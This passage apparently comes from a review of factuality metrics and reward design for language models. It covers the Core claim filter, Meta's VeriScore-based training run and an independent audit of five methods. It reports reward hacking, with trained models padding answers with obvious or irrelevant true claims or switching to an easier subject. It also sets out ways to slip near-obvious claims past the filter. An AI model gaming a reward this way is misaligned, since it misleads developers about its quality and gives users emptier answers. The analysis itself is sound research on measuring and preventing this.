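The weights affect only which claims Core keeps. The algorithm in Appendix A returns a list without weights, and precision is the share of those claims that the evidence supports. A kept claim with a surprisal of 0.2 therefore counts as much as one with a surprisal of 9. *MAD-Fact* (2025), by contrast, includes its importance weights in the precision formula.

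### The padded biography after filtering

The table shows how the filter processes six claims from an invented biography of Michael Collins. The probabilities used to calculate the surprisals are also invented, and ε is 0.05.

| Claim | True? | Surprisal | Weight | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins was the command module pilot on Apollo 11 in 1969. | Yes | 9.21 | 9.16 | Yes |
| The pilot of Apollo 11's command module was Collins. | Yes | 8.52 | 8.47 | No |
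| Collins was a pilot. | Yes | 3.91 | 3.86 | No |
| Collins was born in Chicago. | No | 6.21 | 6.16 | Yes |
| Collins was a person. | Yes | 0 | −0.05 | No |
| Collins breathed. | Yes | 0 | −0.05 | No |

Without the filter, five of the six claims are true, so the precision is 83 percent. With it, the solver keeps only the highest-weighted of the three claims about his work as a pilot, because they form a chain of entailment. The false birthplace stays because it neither entails nor follows from any claim about his career. The two platitudes drop out because their weights are negative. One of the two remaining claims is true, so the precision is 50 percent.

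The same thing happens to the biography whose precision rose from 50 to 75 percent when a model added ten obvious truths. If Core flags all ten as platitudes and drops them, precision returns to 50 percent and F1@20 falls from 75 percent back to 33 percent.

If the model had instead added ten paraphrases of one supported claim, all eleven claims would entail one another. Core would keep only one of them, and the precision would again be 50 percent. Both results assume that the ten original claims do not entail one another and that the models make no mistakes.

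### Scores with and without Core

Jiang and colleagues tested Core with three checking programs: FActScore, SAFE, and a version of FActScore with a different extraction prompt, which splits text into smaller claims. They used biographies and texts about culture and entertainment, geography, and medicine. Each cell in the table gives the precision in percent, first without Core and then with it. "Normal" means text by Mistral before it learned to pad.

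| Domain and program | Normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 | 35.4 → 5.35 |
| Biographies, FActScore with smaller claims | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 | 78.1 → 2.16 | 40.5 → 7.32 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 4.37 |
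| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.41 | 72.7 → 1.00 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 | 80.7 → 1.22 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.07 |

With Core, normal text scores higher than padded text in every row. Without it, Mistral's padded text scores higher in every row, though by only 0.2 points in medicine. The normal medical answers already had a precision of 83.4 percent, so padding could add little.

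Core also restores the difference between the two models. GPT-2's uninformative biographies had almost the same FActScore as Mistral's, but with Core, GPT-2's scored 0.68 percent and Mistral's 36.2 percent. Some of Mistral's uninformative text apparently still contained facts informative enough to pass the Core filter.

#### Why repetitive text scores so low

Removing duplicates doesn't by itself lower the precision of a repetitive text. If a biography gave one true fact in 20 wordings and Core removed the 19 duplicates, one true claim would remain and the precision would be 100 percent. Mistral's repetitive biographies, however, scored only 21.9 percent.

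The researchers' handwritten examples suggest a reason. Some of the sentences about Koechlin give her nationality, but others claim that she is of Indian descent, which doesn't follow from her nationality and is false, since her parents are French. When a model rewords a fact many times, some versions make new and less certain claims, and Core selects the more surprising version whenever it must select between them. The researchers also designed the repetitive style to include several alternatives where the model was unsure of a fact, and most of those guesses would be false.

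The low score is therefore not a direct penalty for repetition. A model could still get high precision with Core by carefully repeating one true and moderately informative fact, or by stating it once and stopping. With Core, precision still favors short answers, so a developer would still need a measure of quantity such as F1@K.

#### Answers with no surviving claims

A score near zero can also mean that Core kept nothing. If every claim is a platitude, S and T are both zero after filtering, and S/T is undefined. The Core paper gives no rule for this case. Counting such texts as zero would help explain GPT-2's average of 0.68 percent, although false claims could also contribute.

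Anyone who used Core as a training reward would have to decide how to score answers with no claims left after filtering. Leaving them out of the average would remove the penalty for writing only platitudes. Scoring them zero would keep that penalty, but would also give zero to an honest statement that the model knows nothing about the person.

### What ordinary answers lose

Core lowered the precision of normal biographies by 4.4 points with FActScore and by 0.4 points with SAFE. The loss was small at every level of fame, from people who rarely appear in the data to very famous ones. For normal answers on other topics, the loss was under 2 points in culture and geography but 12.1 points in medicine.

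Jiang and colleagues do not explain the medical result. SAFE alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the same program produced the smallest loss on biographies. Normal medical answers may contain many safe general statements, such as advice to see a doctor, that inflated the original score. In that case, 71.3 percent would be the better estimate.

The other possibility is that Core penalizes small mistakes more heavily. Suppose a model writes that Collins was the command module pilot on Apollo 11 in 1968, one year too early. The extracting program may list four claims: the full statement, the statement without the year, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. Three of the four are true, so the precision is 75 percent. Core keeps only the full statement, which is false, so the precision drops to zero and the model gets no credit for the correct part of the sentence.

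A medical answer may contain many such chains, because it often combines a drug, a dose, a condition and a group of patients in one sentence. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the 12 points. The researchers had no human scores to compare with Core's, which they considered hard to obtain, so they tested whether Core scored padded text below normal text, as a robust measure should. That test can't show whether Core's score for a normal answer is more accurate than the original score.

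Models lose different amounts from Core's preference for the most precise claim, so the loss can affect their ranking. A model that writes "Collins flew on Apollo 11" is less likely to be wrong than one that adds his role and the year, but each statement counts as one claim if true. Core penalizes platitudes, but among other claims it can favor the vaguer answer.

A later experiment by part of the same group illustrates the problem. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) trained a model to make a claim less specific when the underlying model is uncertain of it. They tested four rewriters using FActScore on Core-filtered claims, and all four raised the score. When asked for more and more confidence, one rewriter changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to a statement that he was born in 1994, and then to one that his birthday was not a typical or common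 date.

The change to "1994" is reasonable if the model doesn't know the day, but the last version tells the reader almost nothing. The experiment shows that precision on filtered claims can still rise as the claims lose content. It doesn't show how a model would exploit the filter, because it used Core to evaluate the rewriters, not to train them.

### Attacks outside the test

Jiang and colleagues tested Core on the two tricks it was built to stop. They trained their models on padding written without regard to the filter, then applied the filter to the models' output. They acknowledge that Core cannot guarantee protection against every adversarial text. A stricter test would let a model repeatedly revise its writing in response to its Core-filtered score.

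#### Facts that are nearly obvious

A writer could get past the filter with claims just above the threshold. "Collins went to school" is true of most astronauts and tells the reader very little, but it doesn't follow from his being a person who exists and breathes. If a model estimates the claim's probability at 80 percent, its surprisal is 0.22, above an ε of 0.05, so Core keeps it unless another claim conflicts with it.

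Because weights don't enter the final score, ten such claims would raise the ten-claim biography's precision from 50 to 75 percent, just as ten obvious truths do without the filter. A larger ε would remove more of these claims, but also some useful facts. A longer list of bleached claims would help against the examples its author thought of.

The list can also keep false statements from being checked. The nine templates for biographies include "is famous" and "is a star", which aren't true of everyone with a Wikipedia page. If a model wrongly calls an obscure official famous, Core treats the claim as a platitude and removes it before fact-checking, so the false statement stays in the biography without affecting the score.

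#### Relevance as an option

Core's basic weight does not depend on the question, so a surprising but irrelevant fact can pass the filter. An optional correction multiplies a claim's weight by 1 if its source sentence is relevant and by 0 if it isn't. This judgment covers the whole sentence, so irrelevant details could keep their weight if the same sentence contains a relevant phrase.

The software that Jiang and colleagues released leaves relevance checks to other tools and, by default, gives every claim the same weight. With these settings, Core removes duplicates but does not measure how informative a claim is. It can keep a platitude, and it may keep "Collins was a pilot" instead of the full statement about Apollo 11. A developer who does not turn on the surprisal weights therefore gets much less protection than the published results suggest.

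The package's example of how to turn them on mistakenly omits the commas between eight of the nine bleached claims, so Python joins those eight into one long string. A user who copies the example therefore compares each claim with two texts instead of nine, and one of the two is much longer than the short sentences that the probability model handles best.

#### Errors in the models

Core depends on small models to judge entailment correctly. If a model misses that two sentences are paraphrases, Core keeps both and the repeated fact counts twice. If it wrongly finds an entailment between two different facts, Core discards one of them. A language model in training could learn to write the kinds of paraphrase that the entailment model misses.

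The researchers tried three entailment models and found that the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but they compared the models only on normal biographies, which have few duplicates to find. The models could still disagree on biographies padded with repeated facts.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme used a single request to a large language model to group equivalent answers for their rewriting experiment. They avoided entailment models, whose groupings they describe as noisy and too sensitive to surface wording. This sensitivity is a particular problem for Core, because a repetitive text restates the same facts in different words.

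The probability estimates behind the weights are also imperfect. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier models for estimating such probabilities as typically small and trained in a simple way to match human ratings. Core uses an estimator of this kind. The paper's own models are larger language models trained on more data and on comparisons between pairs of statements, and they outperformed earlier methods on several tasks. Better estimates would help Core choose between versions of a claim, but every surviving claim would still receive equal credit.

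Verification errors also remain, and they can have a larger effect after filtering. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared two leading checkers with similar overall accuracy, about 76 and 77 percent. On 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers marked fewer than half of the claims that either one marked as unsupported. One wrong verdict changes precision by 5 points in a text with 20 claims, but by 25 points if Core reduces that text to 4 claims.

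### Filters and rewards since Core

No published work appears to have trained a model with a Core-filtered score as its reward. Chen and colleagues' training reward has no term for repeated or trivial claims, and none of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced in 2026 includes a filter like Core. The expectation that Core would resist optimization is therefore still based on fixed examples of padding.

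*TriQua* (2026) adopts the simpler half of the idea, removing duplicates. It scores biographies by splitting claims into smaller units and counting each repeated unit once. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, this brought the unit count closer to human annotators' count. Those biographies were not written to game the measure, so the result shows that removing duplicates also makes measurement more accurate on ordinary text.

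*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a program that filters claims for relevance and then for redundancy. It gives a sentence and its claims to a small version of GPT-5, which returns a subset without duplicates. This model should recognize paraphrases better than the entailment models of 2024. But the program compares only claims from the same sentence, which suits its purpose of removing duplicates created during extraction. A fact repeated in 20 separate sentences would get past this step, whereas Core compares claims across the whole answer.

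Another approach is to penalize every claim, whether true or false. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives a true claim 1 − ε and a false one −ε, where ε is now the penalty for making a claim. Answers that break certain conditions receive −1. The per-claim penalty is meant to stop the model from listing many doubtful claims.

If a claim has probability q of being true, adding it changes the expected reward by q − ε. Claims with q below ε lower the expected reward, so the model scores higher on average by leaving them out. An obvious truth has q close to 1, so it adds almost the maximum reward, more than a useful fact the model is slightly unsure of. Unless the separate conditions exclude it, "Collins was a person" would be among the claims that add the most reward.

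## Meta's training run that rewarded supported facts

A reward that goes up with every true claim encourages a model to write claims that are easy to get right. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, saw this happen when they trained a model on VeriScore, and they added a test of relevance to prevent it. They trained the same model with several versions of the reward, so readers can compare the effects of rewarding precision, detail and relevance. They released the work in August 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

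Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce false statements by reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored 10 and 13 points lower on factual precision than similar models without this step. The researchers suspected that developers had trained reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, so they tried to teach factual reasoning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

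### The training procedure

1. A larger model wrote 7,000 questions that people might ask and that require factual knowledge, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work.
2. For 3,000 of these questions, the small model wrote ten answers each. The researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each question. Their instructions for writing these answers asked for as many names, numbers, dates and other specifics as possible, so the training encouraged detail from the start.
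3. The other questions were for reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each, and the updates made answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check an answer, which was too slow for this procedure. The researchers cut the time to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

An answer in the wrong format received −1. Any other answer received

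R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

As before, T is the number of claims and S is the number of supported ones. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the base model (Llama before this training) and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail, but because it is logarithmic, each further supported claim adds less than the one before.

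The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. The judge is the base model, which first writes its own answer to the question and then chooses the better of the two. It is instructed to compare how well the answers follow the user's request and how good they are overall, without checking facts, which is VeriScore's task, or letting length influence it.

### Why the precision term favors safe claims

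The first term favors longer answers even when precision stays the same. An answer with 10 claims and a precision of 70 percent scores 7/11, or 0.636. An answer with 30 claims and the same precision scores 21/31, or 0.677. The 20 extra claims raise the score by 0.041, although they are no more accurate than the first 10. Amatya and colleagues point out that this incentive remains even if a developer sets λ to zero.

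With natural logarithms and a λ of 0.01, the detail term adds only 0.010 for the same increase from 10 claims to 30, so removing it would cut the reward for that increase by only about a fifth. But the advantage from the first term shrinks quickly in longer answers. It adds only 0.009 for going from 30 claims to 50 at the same precision.

A model can gain more by choosing claims that are easier to support. Suppose it adds one claim that has probability q of finding support. The expected change in the first term is

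(q(T + 1) − S) / ((T + 1)(T + 2))

This is positive whenever q is greater than S/(T + 1), the answer's current score. If 21 of 30 claims have support, adding any claim with a q above 0.677 raises the expected score. An informative fact with a q of 0.6 would therefore lower it, while a platitude with a q of 0.99 would raise it. As the answer's precision improves, the threshold rises and excludes more of the facts that the model has only partly learned, but obvious truths stay above it.

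The formula also discourages a model from admitting ignorance. An answer with no checkable claims scores 0/(0 + 1) = 0, the same as an answer whose claims all lack support. A few true sentences about a related subject score much higher.

### Results with different rewards

Chen and colleagues tested the models on six sets of questions, including requests for biographies. They counted claims with the original VeriScore program, which uses different language models from those they used in training. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each answer with the base model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won, so 50 percent means GPT-4o found the two models equally good.

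| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, weak detail weight | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
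| All three, strong detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by almost 25 points and cut the number of unsupported claims by more than half. The answers also contained more supported claims, although λ was zero. But GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more often than the trained model's. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking and found that some of the facts were less relevant to the questions.

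Adding a small reward for detail produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. The high precision is surprising because a model that must state more facts would normally have to include some it is less likely to get right. The researchers examined the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

The claim counts fit this explanation. Compared with the model trained on precision alone, this one made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95 percent of the added claims were therefore supported, compared with about 75 percent of all the other model's claims. A small model is unlikely to have learned that many additional, nearly certain facts about each subject, but it can easily produce general truths about the subject's category.

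Such claims raise precision without correcting any errors, just as obvious truths do in a padded biography. The reader has to read more text to find the same useful facts, so the answer can get worse even as both of its factuality scores rise.

The win rate alone doesn't show that irrelevance was the cause. The base model invented many precise details, and a judge that doesn't check facts may have favored them. LLM judges have known biases of this kind. Chen and colleagues relied on reading the answers and did not report how many irrelevant claims each version of the model made. They also reported only one result for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

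### The question about Leon Wildes

In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer left out that Wildes was the New York lawyer who successfully defended John Lennon and Yoko Ono against deportation in the 1970s.

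The table uses invented numbers to show how training can reinforce such an answer. Each of the four answers has 20 claims, λ is zero, and the judge prefers all three biographies to the base model's answer. The last two columns show how far each answer's reward is from the group's average, first without the relevance term and then with it.

| Answer | Supported claims | First term | Without relevance term | With μ = 0.1 |
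|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography A | 5 | 0.24 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Biography B | 6 | 0.29 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Biography C | 7 | 0.33 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Facts about immigration law | 19 | 0.90 | +0.46 | +0.39 |

With or without the relevance term, the update makes all three biographies less likely and the facts about immigration law more likely. The term only shrinks the distances a little. The judge's approval adds only 0.1 to the reward, about as much as ten points of precision, whereas changing the subject raises precision by 60 points or more. The relevance term is therefore weakest when the model knows least about the subject, which is also when changing the subject raises precision most.

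The judge's term can matter more on familiar subjects. If four answers have precisions between 68 and 74 percent, the judge's 0.1 outweighs any difference among them, so the update favors the answers the judge preferred. This may be why such a small weight had a large effect on the average win rate.

#### Reciting one article

Chen and colleagues' extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article for every question, can also test the reward they chose. Suppose the article has 100 claims, all supported, and the judge always rejects it. With λ at zero and μ at 0.1, it scores 100/101, or 0.99. A relevant answer with 35 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.69, plus 0.1 for the judge's approval, for a total of 0.79. The useless answer still scores higher, and a positive λ would widen the gap.

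No model in the study learned to do this. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already writes now and then, and a model is very unlikely to answer a question about lenses with an unrelated encyclopedia article. The training also penalized moving too far from the starting model. But switching from an immigration lawyer to immigration law is a much smaller change of subject, and a model that knows little about the lawyer may do it without being trained to.

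### What the relevance term improved

Adding the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5 percent, with precision alone rewarded, to 54.4 percent. Precision fell by only 1.6 points, and the model made one fewer supported claim per answer. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Its λ is zero, so their main result doesn't use the detail term.

Another of their experiments suggests that controlling length would not have been enough, because choosing answers for precision can lower how a judge rates them even when the length hardly changes. They trained a model to prefer the more precise of two answers, using only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10 percent. Its precision was 67.8 percent, almost the same as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8 percent.

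The improvement in win rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test resembles the reward. In training, the model received a bonus if a judge preferred its answer to the base model's, and the win rate measures how often GPT-4o prefers it in the same comparison. GPT-4o is a stronger judge with different instructions, so the model did more than learn the quirks of one judge. But it could still have learned to write in a way that LLM judges in general prefer.

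Testing with a different version of VeriScore makes it less likely that the model merely exploited mistakes by the language models that checked claims in training. But both versions count supported claims even if they don't answer the question, so a model that exploits this will score well on both.

#### An unusually large gain on hard questions

Better recall alone can't easily explain the results on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-checked questions. The base model had a precision of 22.2 percent and gave 7.8 supported claims per answer. The main model had a precision of 54.8 percent and gave 20.2 supported claims. DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, had a precision of 22.3 percent and gave 10.9 supported claims.

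Leaving out doubtful claims can raise precision but not the number of supported claims. The model also probably didn't learn many new facts, since the reward gave it a score without the text of the evidence. It must have either stated facts it knew but had previously left out, or moved to easier facts. Chen and colleagues give an example of the first but did not measure how often each happened. The main model's win rate on these questions was 47.1 percent, its lowest on any of the six sets and the only one below 50, which suggests that some of the gain came from easier facts.

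On the biographies, by contrast, the main model made 14.8 supported claims per answer and DeepSeek-V3 made 24.0, as one would expect from their sizes.

#### An answer from the main model

Chen and colleagues also printed two answers to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The base model's answer included invented details, such as the claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The main model's answer left out this kind of detail, correctly gave 1736 as the founding year, and added the street address. It would be the better answer for most readers.

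The answer also contained a good deal of padding. It gave the hospital's address, its founding to care for the poor, and its range of medical specialties twice each. It noted that the hospital can handle emergencies, which is true of almost any major hospital. The base model's answer repeated itself too, so the training may not have caused this. But the relevance term did not remove it, and there is no obvious reason it should have. The judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, so a model can add empty detail and keep its bonus as long as the answer still looks better than the base model's.

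### Why a larger detail weight brought the problem back

With the relevance term in place, raising λ to 0.1 increased the number of supported claims to 44.2, which is 88 percent more than the base model's. The win rate fell to 45.7 percent. Chen and colleagues concluded that reward hacking had returned, though in a milder form than with precision alone.

This is unsurprising given the weights. If we treat the average results of the main model and the one trained on the strong detail weight as two ways of answering the same question, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims raises the logarithm by about 0.41. The table shows how much reward this increase adds at each detail weight.

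| Effect on the reward | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| More supported claims | +0.004 | +0.041 |
| Precision lower by 1.1 points | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| Win rate lower by 8.7 points | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Total | −0.016 | +0.021 |

This change would lower the model's reward under the weak detail weight but raise it under the strong one, even though the judge prefers the resulting answers less often. The calculation is rough because the win rates come from GPT-4o, not the judge used in training. Still, it shows that a large enough reward for detail outweighs the relevance term's penalty for irrelevant detail.

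The model with the strong detail weight made 15.2 more supported claims per answer than the main model, but also 6.2 more unsupported ones, so supported claims made up about 71 percent of the increase. When the weak detail weight was added without the relevance term, they made up 95 percent. One reason for the lower share may be that the judge discouraged the most obvious digressions. Another is that a strong reward for detail makes riskier claims worthwhile. In an answer with 21 supported claims out of 30, a λ of 0.1 lowers the probability at which a new claim breaks even from 68 to 59 percent.

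Chen and colleagues consider both the main model and the version with the weak detail weight reasonable choices, depending on how much related information a user wants. A developer who wants longer answers would therefore have to tune the two weights together and watch the win rate. The right balance may differ between models, since it depends on how many easy facts each can produce and on how strict the judge is.

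### Human checks and other models

No human evaluated the answers. Chen and colleagues explain that checking the facts in long answers by hand is too expensive. But a person can mark the irrelevant claims in an answer without searching for evidence, which should cost much less. Even a small sample marked this way would have shown how much of the increase in supported claims was useful.

They also trained only one model, with 8 billion parameters. *Only Say What You Know* used the three-part reward as a baseline on several other models and measured the results with VeriScore's F1@K. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 61.5 to 68.0, but Qwen3-14B's rose by less than 2 points, and the scores of the two smaller Qwen3 models fell slightly. The paper does not measure relevance separately, so its results don't show whether Llama improved by stating useful facts. Amatya and colleagues did not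 recover the published gains in an independent reproduction that used about a tenth of the training steps.

There is better evidence that the hacking occurs in more than one model. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore as a reward for two Qwen3 models. The larger model's share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9 to 40.6 percent, but its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers to everyday requests, also fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4. The researchers say a model can exploit the reward by adding correct but irrelevant facts or by replacing informative details with trivially true generalities.

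They proposed a reward without partial credit. An answer receives 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding an obvious truth to an answer therefore cannot raise its score. With this reward, the larger model's AlpacaEval score stayed nearly level at 53.9. In biographies it made 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

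This reward removes the incentive to pad but restores the incentive to say very little, because a short answer contains fewer claims that could be contradicted. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers.

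## An independent audit of five factuality training methods

Groups that train models for factuality usually test their own methods, each with a different base model, set of questions and checking program, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a comparison of five methods. They used each method to train the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored all the results the same way. They also counted the true claims in the answers that did not address the request.

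### What the five methods reward

- Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had a model write several answers to each factual request and trained it to prefer the answer with the highest factual precision to the one with the lowest.
- Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, trained a model toward answers with a high F1@100 and toward sentences whose claims all had support.
- Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, added or subtracted a point for the format, and added the share of supported claims in the model's reasoning.
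- Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, gave a point for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty that depended on whether the model seemed to know the answer and gave it consistently.
- FactGRPO is the name that Amatya and colleagues use for the method in Meta's training run, which rewards precision and relevance and can also reward detail.

The KnowRL and FAITH rewards suit short questions with one correct answer. Neither has an obvious meaning for a request such as a biography.

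### Almost no gain over the untrained model

The main test used VeriScore to score answers to 490 biography requests and 248 general requests for facts from Alpaca-Fact. None of the five trained models had significantly higher precision or F1@K than the untrained model on either set. None was significantly more accurate on about 1,800 short questions either. The FactGRPO and FAITH models lost about 18 and 25 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

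Two significant gains appeared, both on biographies, after the researchers stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision rose because its answers were very short, and FactGRPO's F1@20 rose by 1.7 points. But FactGRPO's gain was no longer significant when the researchers included its final model in the median that sets K, which raised K from 20 to 23.

These results don't rule out the methods, because the researchers trained each model only once, with less computation than the original groups used, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Some published gains did hold up in the original setups. Huang and Chen's released model made 6 percent more supported claims than its base model and 19 percent fewer unsupported ones. A full-size version of FLAME improved factual precision on biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, compared with a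 published gain of 5.6. But its win rate against the standard model was only 37.7 percent, compared with the 51.2 percent that Lin and colleagues reported.

### Counting filler claims

VeriScore also credits irrelevant claims, so Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request. They counted a claim as filler if VeriScore marked it as supported and the language model labeled it irrelevant.

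They then recalculated the scores without giving credit for irrelevant claims. The published averages are consistent with counting filler claims in the total, T, but not in the supported claims, S. If so, the drop in an answer's precision equals the share of its claims that are filler. In the table, the number of filler claims is the average number of supported claims before filtering minus the average after filtering.

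| Model | Biographies: filler claims per answer | Biographies: precision (%) | General requests: filler claims per answer | General requests: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 | 35.1 → 28.3 | 4.0 | 61.8 → 49.1 |
| FLAME | 0.9 | 33.8 → 29.4 | 3.7 | 62.1 → 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 1.3 | 34.3 → 28.4 | 3.7 | 59.8 → 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 1.3 | 28.1 → 23.7 | 3.9 | 58.2 → 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 1.1 | 34.2 → 30.1 | 4.4 | 62.4 → 47.1 |
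| FAITH | 0.0 | 37.4 → 37.2 | 0.0 | 10.1 → 9.7 |

For every method except FAITH, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. The methods that answer at length each produced filler in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, or 36 to 46 percent, with FactGRPO the lowest.

Some individual answers were more extreme than the averages. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do, such as considering the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term of the reward, although the average reward for the FactGRPO method was about 0.3. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the much better known soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

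These examples come from a first training run that left out the relevance term, but a term worth at most 0.1 would hardly have affected the ranking of such answers. The researchers repeated the run with the full reward, and the table reports the second model. In both runs, biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards on average.

#### How reliable the relevance labels are

Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99 percent of the "relevant" labels but only 55 percent of the "irrelevant" ones. The filter therefore wrongly removes credit from many relevant claims, so the measured drops in precision are an upper bound on the true drops.

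If 55 percent of the filler claims were truly irrelevant, the drops would shrink to about 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general requests. This correction is rough because, unlike ordinary answers, the sample had roughly equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, and of supported and unsupported ones. The 55 percent also excludes claims on which the two researchers disagreed. They had instructions to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, which probably made the filter look better than it is.

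SAFE's relevance check had the same weakness, and it also discarded good claims. In another case from Song and colleagues, the answer to a question about especially beautiful castles included the construction dates of a Sicilian castle, and SAFE discarded them.

#### Repeated claims and song titles

A relevance filter does little to catch the other kinds of empty detail. The researchers' rule for biographies counted any fact about the person's life or work as relevant, so obvious facts and repeated ones could pass.

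In an example of repetition from the audit's appendix, VeriScore listed the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader twice, in versions that differed by one letter, and gave credit for both. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them as supported. The two researchers judged that 24 of the 300 sampled claims (8 percent) were not claims at all.

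Amatya and colleagues did not count repeated claims across the benchmark, but they found frequent repetition in a separate attempt to reproduce FactAlign with Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model. Before the factuality training, a third of this model's long answers contained a sentence that appeared at least three times. This is strong evidence against SAFE's assumption that models do not repeat facts, at least for small models asked to write as much detail as they can.

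After training, the share of such answers fell to 19 percent. The model repeated itself less even though the reward could have encouraged repetition, since F1@100 credits repeated claims until an answer has 100 supported ones.

### Whether training caused the filler

The untrained model wrote about as much filler as the trained ones. On biographies it averaged 1.4 filler claims, more than any trained model. On general requests it averaged 4.0, and only the FactGRPO model averaged more, at 4.4. Most of the filler was therefore present before training, though Amatya and colleagues describe it as reward hacking.

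The audit shows that the FactGRPO reward can be exploited, since biographies with more filler received higher rewards. To show that training added filler, the researchers would also need a training run in which both the reward and the amount of filler rose.

The audit's FactGRPO run lasted 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, which gave the model little chance to learn to hack the reward. In the first run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80, a tiny change compared with the variation between batches. Precision, F1@K and the number of supported claims also stayed close to their levels after the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning.

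The increase from 4.0 to 4.4 filler claims on general requests could be an early sign of a problem. The FactGRPO model also made fewer supported claims than the untrained model, so the share of supported claims that were filler rose from 20 to 25 percent. But the supervised fine-tuning, which already encouraged detail, could explain this increase, and the audit does not report filler counts after that stage alone.

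Another check suggests that the biographies did not become less relevant. The researchers compared each biography's claims with the subject's Wikipedia article instead of search results. An article about Suarez would not support general facts about soil and climate, so this check works as a rough test of relevance. The FactGRPO model's precision was significantly higher than the untrained model's, although it had been slightly lower with web search. If training had added many off-topic facts, the switch to Wikipedia should have lowered the FactGRPO model's precision more than the untrained model's. But the test is crude, because the articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and many of the others were probably relevant.

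Meta's original experiments are better evidence that training can add filler, because Chen and colleagues trained for much longer and saw the win rate fall as supported claims increased. But they did not count irrelevant claims. Applying the relevance labels of Amatya and colleagues to answers from the start and end of a full-length run would provide that count.

### Raising precision by saying less

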